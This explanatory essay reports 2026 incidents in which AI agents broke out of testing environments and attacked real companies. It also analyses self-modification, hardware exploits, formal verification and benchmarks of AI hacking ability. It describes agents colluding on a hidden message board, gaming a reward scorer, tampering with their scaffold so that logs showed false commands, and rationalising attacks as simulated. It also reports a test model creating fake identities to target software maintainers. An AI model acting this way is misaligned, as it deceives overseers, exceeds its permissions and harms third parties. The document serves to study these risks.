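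Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator access to one group of its computers and downloaded four private code repositories. On July 19, agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until July 20.

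OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

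OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal when they attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues give a different explanation. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

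OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that the models were misaligned. It names four causes: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

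### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents, then a fourth in August. All four happened in exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In each exercise, Claude was given a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude was also running without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models.

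| Model | What it entered | How it behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company with the same name as the fictional target, including a database with several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Systems that installed a malicious software package it had published, then a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
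| An internal research model | One company's internet-facing application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties' systems | Attacked them after it was unable to abort its task |

Fifteen real systems installed the package that Mythos 5 published during the hour or so it was on the public registry. The first three incidents required little sophistication. Claude mostly exploited weak passwords and services with no login, and Anthropic reports that Claude neither found nor used any complex flaw.

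In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the incidents and varied the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had originally stopped its attack on its own, but it continued in most of the restarted runs.

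Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident that is not among these four. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

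### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed on August 5 that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw in another company's systems during a test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that let the model reach the internet, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a "full retrospective".

Google's incident happened in May but became public only in September. Irregular ran that test too. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) cites a Google vice-president's account that Gemini found public information online and guessed the login details for three websites it wrongly identified as part of the test. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes the incident to the testing partner's misconfiguration.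 Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Gemini took no information from the systems it entered.

These cases are weaker evidence of skill than OpenAI's. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), configuration errors gave the Meta and Anthropic models internet access, while OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. A program can guess passwords with very little understanding of the system they protect. OpenAI's agents had to work out how several unfamiliar systems behaved and combine weaknesses in more than one of them.

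### Whether any of the models changed itself

None of the developers has reported that a model changed its own weights or architecture during these incidents. Anthropic says that in its first three cases Claude did not "exfiltrate itself", and that the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems. Meta and Google have released much less detail, but nothing they have described would require a model to alter itself.

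OpenAI's agents did change some of the software around them. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had replaced part of the system that carried out their commands, so that their records showed one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained such false entries, all apparently small tests. Because this changed the agents' own scaffold, it counts as self-modification in the broad sense if it lasted beyond a single command. It helped the agents conceal their actions but did not improve their ability to carry them out.

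The message board made more difference to what they could achieve. It was a shared memory where one agent could leave tools and discoveries for hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the same results alone. Writing such notes is among the easiest forms of self-modification.

OpenAI's training changed the research model's weights in the months before the attack. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the program and received a reward, so gradient descent made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. The model's cheating had influenced its own later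 weights, but there is no sign that it was trying to do this.

An experiment at Anthropic also suggests that such training matters. Researchers built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and made its flaws easy to exploit, so that the test would measure willingness more than skill. Eight ordinary Claude models never attacked the simulated company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers had trained to cheat for rewards attacked it in 38% of runs.

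The incidents therefore show that a model can carry out a serious attack without rewriting its weights. They leave open whether the models could have rewritten them, because none of the tests included that task or supplied the weight files.

### What self-modification would add to an attacker

The ability to rewrite itself may make an attacker much more dangerous even if the attack doesn't require it. OpenAI's agents could carry what they had learned into later runs only through the notes they left for one another. By the morning of July 12, many of the runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. This, together with a lack of useful results, led to a sharp fall in activity against Hugging Face. If the agents could have written their new skills into weights, any later copy would have started with those skills.

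Self-modification could also remove restraints, including some outside the model's weights. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's scaffold and standing instructions. An agent that could rewrite the scaffold and instructions might undo most of that reduction without changing its weights.

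Restraints that a model learned in training are harder to remove, and a model might not want to remove them. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that an AI would repair itself according to its existing idea of a flaw. A model that valued its restraints would have a reason to keep them, but one that saw them as an obstacle to finishing its task would have a reason to remove them. The supplement warns that an AI could undo its developers' progress "in an afternoon" if it reflected on its goals and decided it preferred others.

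The ability to rewrite itself might help an attacking system most by letting it keep improving. At present, a model's hacking skill improves mainly when its developer trains a new version, which the developer can test before release. An attacker that could improve its own weights would not have to wait for a new version. How much this would matter depends on whether each improvement made the next one easier.

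A deployed model usually cannot write to its own weights, so to edit itself it would first have to break into its developer's systems or persuade somebody to give it access. Even then, a company normally runs many copies of a model, and changing one copy would not change the others.

For such a model, hacking could be a means to self-modification, whereas people who imagined a seed AI expected self-modification to come first. OpenAI's agents moved partway toward this when they gained control of a research cluster and access to login tokens for the service that stored the company's cloud secrets. OpenAI does not report that they reached any model's weights. Afterwards it moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and announced tighter control over access to model weights in general.

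Models with public weights have no such barrier. An agent that runs on one can download an exact copy of itself and edit it, if it has a computer large enough to run the result. OpenAI expects open models to match the hacking ability of its own models "soon". Once they do, the main obstacles to such an agent rewriting itself will be how little it understands about its weights and the cost of the hardware.

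## What an attacker needs: a way in and a learned skill

An AI may not need to understand itself to attack other computers, but people who are sceptical about AI hackers emphasise two other requirements. The target must have an interface that outside input can reach, and the attacker must have learned the skill to use it. Without both, they argue, an AI can't attack a system, however intelligent it is in other ways.

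### Designed-in interfaces and unintended channels

Let s be the state of a computer system, meaning everything in its memory, and let x be something an outsider can set, such as the content of a message. The system's next state is

s′ = f(s, x)

If changing x can change s′, then x is a channel into the system. A designed-in interface is a channel the builder provided for outside input, such as a login page, a network connection or a software updater. An unintended channel is one the builder never meant as an input, such as heat or electrical interference.

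The builder also has some idea, written down or not, of what each input should do. Call this g(s, x). Most exploits use a designed-in interface and an input for which

f(s, x) ≠ g(s, x)

because the builder overlooked that input. A guessed password is an exception, since the login page does exactly what its builder intended but the wrong person is using it.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a good example in FFmpeg, a program that decodes video and is meant to accept files from strangers. A video frame can consist of several slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the frame belongs to. Each entry is a 16-bit number, from 0 to 65,535, and 65,535 means "no slice". Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame, but if someone makes a frame with 65,536, the last slice gets the number 65,535,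 and FFmpeg treats an empty position as part of that slice. It then writes outside the memory it should be using and crashes. Human reviewers and automatic testing tools had missed this flaw for 16 years.

The package service that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet was also an interface built on purpose, but the agents used it in a way its builders had not intended.

### Attacks through the hardware

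Stories about superhuman hackers often feature unintended channels, because these seem to make every machine vulnerable. The best-known real example is Rowhammer. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, and a program that repeatedly accesses the same rows can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows enough to flip bits it has no permission to change.

Sceptics with experience of building secure hardware point out how much has to go right for such an attack:

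- The attacker has to know the exact hardware and software, and which bit to flip.
- The target has to run code that the attacker supplied, for minutes or even days without interruption.
- The target must not check and repair its memory often enough to undo the damage.
- The flipped bits must not crash the target first, as they usually do.
- No other computer can be checking the target's results.

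The last condition rules out many safety-critical systems, which run three computers and go with the majority. If a particular flip has a probability p of happening in one computer at a given moment, the probability of it happening in at least two of the three is about

3p²

If p is one in a million, that is three in a trillion. The formula assumes that the computers fail independently, so it applies to random hardware faults. If all three run the same flawed program, one bad input can make all three fail.

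Other unintended channels have similar limits. Researchers have made a computer with no network equipment send out Wi-Fi signals, but only by running a program already on it. Others have flipped bits using only network traffic, but they could not choose which bits, and the method needs a flood of messages that a network switch can easily limit.

Eight years after the discovery of Rowhammer, researchers had reproduced it dozens of times, but nobody had reported a criminal or a spy using it. Attacks may have gone unnoticed, or attackers may have had no reason to bother, since people were still opening infected attachments and plugging in USB drives they had found. The record therefore shows that hardware attacks are difficult for people, but it is only weak evidence about what a much more capable attacker could do.

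### How hard a target can be

Engineers can build a machine that an outsider has almost no chance of attacking remotely. Its program is stored in read-only memory, and the processor runs no other code. It has no browser or user accounts. Separate network equipment drops every message that arrives too fast or in an unexpected format, and encryption keeps out messages from unknown senders. Some satellites and safety-critical machines come close to this.

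Sceptics often say that hacking is not magic, which is right in the sense that intelligence alone doesn't create a way in. If no input from an attacker can affect the machine, greater intelligence won't help the attacker get in.

However, few useful systems can be this simple. A very simple machine is safe because little in it can go wrong, but whether a complex one is safe depends on its code and the inputs it accepts. For example, a system that monitors internet traffic for signs of an AI that has escaped from its developer can't drop unexpected messages, because those are the ones it has to read.

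Its builders could still limit the damage. They could spread the traffic over many computers and let each one send alerts only in a fixed format, through a simple separate device. A central supervisor would accept only these alerts and a regular signal that each computer is still running, and a person would review every alert. An attacker who took over one computer could raise a false alarm or suppress a real one, but could not take over the supervisor by sending it arbitrary messages. An imperfect detector makes both mistakes anyway, so detection quality might matter more than the detector's security.

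The detector would also have to keep up with new AI systems. Unless its owners got a very difficult task right the first time, they would have to update it. The updater would then be another interface, and an attacker could target the people who write the updates.

Some evidence suggests that AI models would try this. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports on independent evaluations described in OpenAI's system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. In these simulated tests, Astra targeted the volunteers who maintain public software and created fake identities. A supply chain attack reaches a target through software the target already trusts, so even a well-defended machine can be compromised through the people who supply its updates.

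Careful maintenance does help. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data and one of the most heavily checked programs in the world. Claude Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and reported four others that were not real. Other AI tools had already searched the code, so this suggests that a program's owners can remove most of the flaws that current tools can find, not that AI is bad at finding them.

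### What a formal proof guarantees

Owners can go further and have a program formally verified, which means proving mathematically that it does what its specification says. Such a proof has the form

for all s and x: if A(s, x), then S(s, f(s, x))

where A stands for the assumptions and S for the specification. Testing checks some inputs, but a proof covers every input that satisfies the assumptions, including those that nobody thought of. A verified video decoder would not have had FFmpeg's flaw, as long as its specification required it to stay within its own memory.

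The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers completed a proof for about 8,700 lines of code in 2009. The proof originally assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and a small amount of handwritten machine-level code were correct. Rowhammer breaks the hardware assumption, which requires memory to keep its contents until the program changes them.

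A specification can also leave out something the owner cares about. A program may return only permitted answers but take longer to return some than others, which can reveal a secret to anyone who times it. And an employee can still give away a password even if the login page has been proved to meet its specification.

Many programmers settle for a weaker guarantee by using a memory-safe language, which stops programs from accessing memory they shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw that Mythos Preview found in a program that lets several virtual computers share one real machine and is written in such a language. These languages let programmers switch off the protection in marked passages, and programmers must do this in code that controls hardware. The flaw was in one of these passages. The model could use it to write outside the permitted memory but couldn't build a working exploit.

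Verification therefore leaves an attacker with fewer places to look: the assumptions, the gaps in the specification, the unverified code and the people. This is a large improvement on ordinary software, which is mostly what current AI models encounter.

### What Schneier thought an AI would need

The sceptics' other argument is about the attacker. In 2021 the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *When AIs Start Hacking* that an AI could invent a new hack only if someone formalised all the rules of the environment so that a computer could use them, set a goal, and provided feedback on how well the AI was doing.

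Games meet these conditions easily, which is why the early examples came from simulations. In one simulated football match, an AI learned to kick the ball out of play, because the goalkeeper then had to leave the goal open to throw it back in. Schneier expected the ambiguity of most real systems to protect them for a while.

He didn't expect it to protect software. In the Belfer Center's *Exploring a World of AI Hackers*, he wrote that AIs were "still not very good" at finding flaws in code but would soon surpass humans. There is a lot of code to learn from, flaws follow patterns, and a training program can reward success.

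Carlini and colleagues' 2026 method meets Schneier's conditions differently. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave Mythos Preview a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration.

Nobody had to turn the goal into a formula, because the model could work from the request. The rules were already formal, since a program's code specifies exactly what it will do. Feedback came from running the program with a tool that reliably detects memory errors. Schneier was therefore largely right about what makes a target suitable for AI. But people no longer have to prepare each new target, because a general-purpose model can read the rules and arrange most of the feedback itself.

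### How well current models attack

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of security tasks that leading models could complete doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. The institute measures length by how long a task takes a human expert, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds 80% of the time. If H₀ is the length at the start, the length after t months is

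H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/4.7)

which makes the tasks 5.9 times as long after a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could manage tasks of about 16 minutes. By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, so the tests could no longer measure its limit. Those six tasks had few human timings behind them, and the institute isn't sure whether the trend has sped up.

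Longer tests put a model in a simulated network, called a cyber range, where it must carry out an entire attack. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

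The security company Irregular used real software and devices instead. The challenges in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had no planted flaws, and some required the model to find a flaw nobody knew about.

| Test | Target | Result | Limits of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small simulated company network | Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts | No defenders, and the model started inside the network |
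| Cooling Tower | Another small simulated network | Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts | No defenders, and the model started inside the network |
| Zero Energy | Better-secured simulated network | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts | No security team, and a set-up error gave the model a head start |
| FrontierCyber | Real software and devices | GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges | At least one target had a standard protection switched off |

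GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34 of the FrontierCyber challenges. Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the highest category, "Elite". Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) goes further, placing the model in the company's "Critical" category. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In expert-led assessments, it combined several flaws to break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer underneath. In Irregular's browser test, the browser's sandbox was off, so Astra's exploit there would not have been enough to take over an ordinary browser. The two assessments used different targets, and "hardened" has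 no agreed meaning, so they don't necessarily conflict. Under both, there are still some targets that no model has been shown to break into.

A real network would be harder to attack in other ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) notes that the company's cyber ranges had no defenders who might notice and stop an attack. They also lacked the clutter of a network in daily use, which made the best route easier to find. But the incidents of summer 2026 took place on real networks, and the owners did not stop them at once.

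### Whether anyone has to teach the skill

Most of the evidence suggests that an AI can learn to hack without being trained to, so developers could not control the danger just by withholding that training. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws, and they attribute its ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

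The skill still draws on earlier training. A model that has read public code, manuals and reports of past flaws has been taught a good deal about security, even if nobody intended it. Repairing a program also takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model as the first that OpenAI directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. The model solved 77.6% of a set of security challenges, but its predecessor had already solved 67.4% without such training. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), general improvements in the company's models had also brought jumps in capability.

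The gain looks even smaller in the system card, which reports no material change on the hardest security challenges when each model had many attempts, and a rise from 87% to 90% in finding and exploiting flaws in web applications. The training may have made the model more reliable without enabling it to solve harder problems, though the two models also differed in other ways.

Later specialised models also show mixed results. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber is better than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol at turning flaws into exploits, but worse at the open-ended task of searching code for a flaw, demonstrating it and reporting it. A specialised name also doesn't always indicate greater ability, as OpenAI designed the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests and made it more capable only in an update.

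Similar rates of progress on security and software tasks also suggest that much of the skill comes from general coding ability. The AI Security Institute compares its doubling time of 4.7 months for security tasks with 4.2 months for software tasks in METR's data. This is supporting evidence at best, because both trends could have another cause, such as growth in the computing used for training.

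An attacker has to learn its skill, as the sceptics say, but a developer can teach it without intending to. The evidence so far concerns the move from writing and fixing software to attacking it, which are closely related skills. It doesn't show that a model could learn to attack a kind of system for which it had no relevant text and no way to try things out.

### Four systems compared

A fixed tic-tac-toe machine has nine buttons, and circuits that people cannot reprogram through them. The game has 5,478 possible positions, so there are at most

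5,478 × 9 = 49,302

combinations of a position and a button. A computer could check the machine's response to all of them in well under a second. If every response is correct, nobody can exploit the machine through its buttons, however intelligent they are. They would have to open the case or interfere with the power supply. The machine is equally harmless as an attacker, because it can't learn and can only display moves.

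A Go network shows what happens when a system is extremely skilled but has almost no way to act. Its output is one of the 361 points on the board or a pass. Each choice carries

log₂ 362 ≈ 8.5 bits

of information, so 125 moves in one game carry about 1,060 bits, or 133 bytes. That would be enough room for a very short program. But the software that receives the moves only places stones, and does not run the moves as code. However well AlphaZero played, it could not have used that ability to break into a computer.

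Such a network might learn to win by crashing its opponent. A reader's comment below Schneier's essay describes a Go program that played absurdly far away on an unlimited board, which made its opponents run out of memory and crash. The comment gives no source, ordinary Go has a board of fixed size, and researchers usually tell the story about a version of tic-tac-toe. Training could still plausibly produce this exploit, because all of Schneier's conditions hold. The game has precise rules and a goal, and a crashed opponent counts as a win. The program could learn the exploit without any concept of memory. A flaw that didn't help it win would go undiscovered, because training would never reward using it.

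A language model that can only write to one person has a much wider range of outputs, and that person can do things the model can't. The model has no direct effect on any computer if the person only reads its text, but the person can connect it to one by pasting its suggestions into a command line. Models have learned the relevant knowledge from an enormous amount of human writing, and the fake identities in Astra's tests suggest that some will use deception. But those tests were simulations in which the model could take actions, so they don't show how often text alone would persuade somebody to do something harmful.

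A person is an interface in a somewhat different sense from a network connection. People can refuse, ask a colleague or lose interest, and no known message makes everyone comply. An organisation can also limit what one persuaded employee can do, for example by requiring two people to approve a change.

A command line and a network connection give an agent a way to act, and current models also have the skill. Such an agent can send almost any message to any computer that accepts messages from the internet, and it can write a program, run it and learn from the result. Its success then depends on the target, and the agent that took over a simulated company network would make no progress against the tic-tac-toe machine.

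Developers can move a model from one of these situations to another in minutes without changing its weights. Giving a chatbot a command line only lets it use skills it already has. A model's ability on its own is therefore a poor guide to what it could do as part of a larger system.

### Where the two views agree and differ

The sceptics' claims are compatible with Soares's argument that an AI might become dangerous before it could understand its own mind. An attacker could need a way in and the skill to use it without needing to understand its own weights. Human intruders, for example, need access and skill but don't need to understand their own brains.

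The sceptics' conditions also apply to self-modification, which requires access to the weights and some knowledge of how networks work. At present they suggest that attacks on other systems will come before self-modification, because far more computers accept messages from strangers than give a model access to its own weights.

The two sides still disagree about how much protection the conditions provide. Sceptics correctly point out that some machines are nearly impossible to attack remotely. But an attacker can choose among millions of targets, most of which run large programs, install updates and depend on people who make mistakes. A few very secure machines do little to protect the rest, though their security matters a great deal if they control something as dangerous as a reactor.

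They also disagree about how well an attacker's skill will transfer to unfamiliar systems. Sceptics think an AI would need new training, or at least a way to experiment, before it could attack a new kind of system. Those who expect a much more capable AI think it could work out more from general knowledge, and might find unintended channels that nobody has considered. Current models have found flaws that people had missed for decades, which favours the second view for software. But those flaws were in the programs' intended interfaces, and the models could usually test their ideas on a copy of the program.
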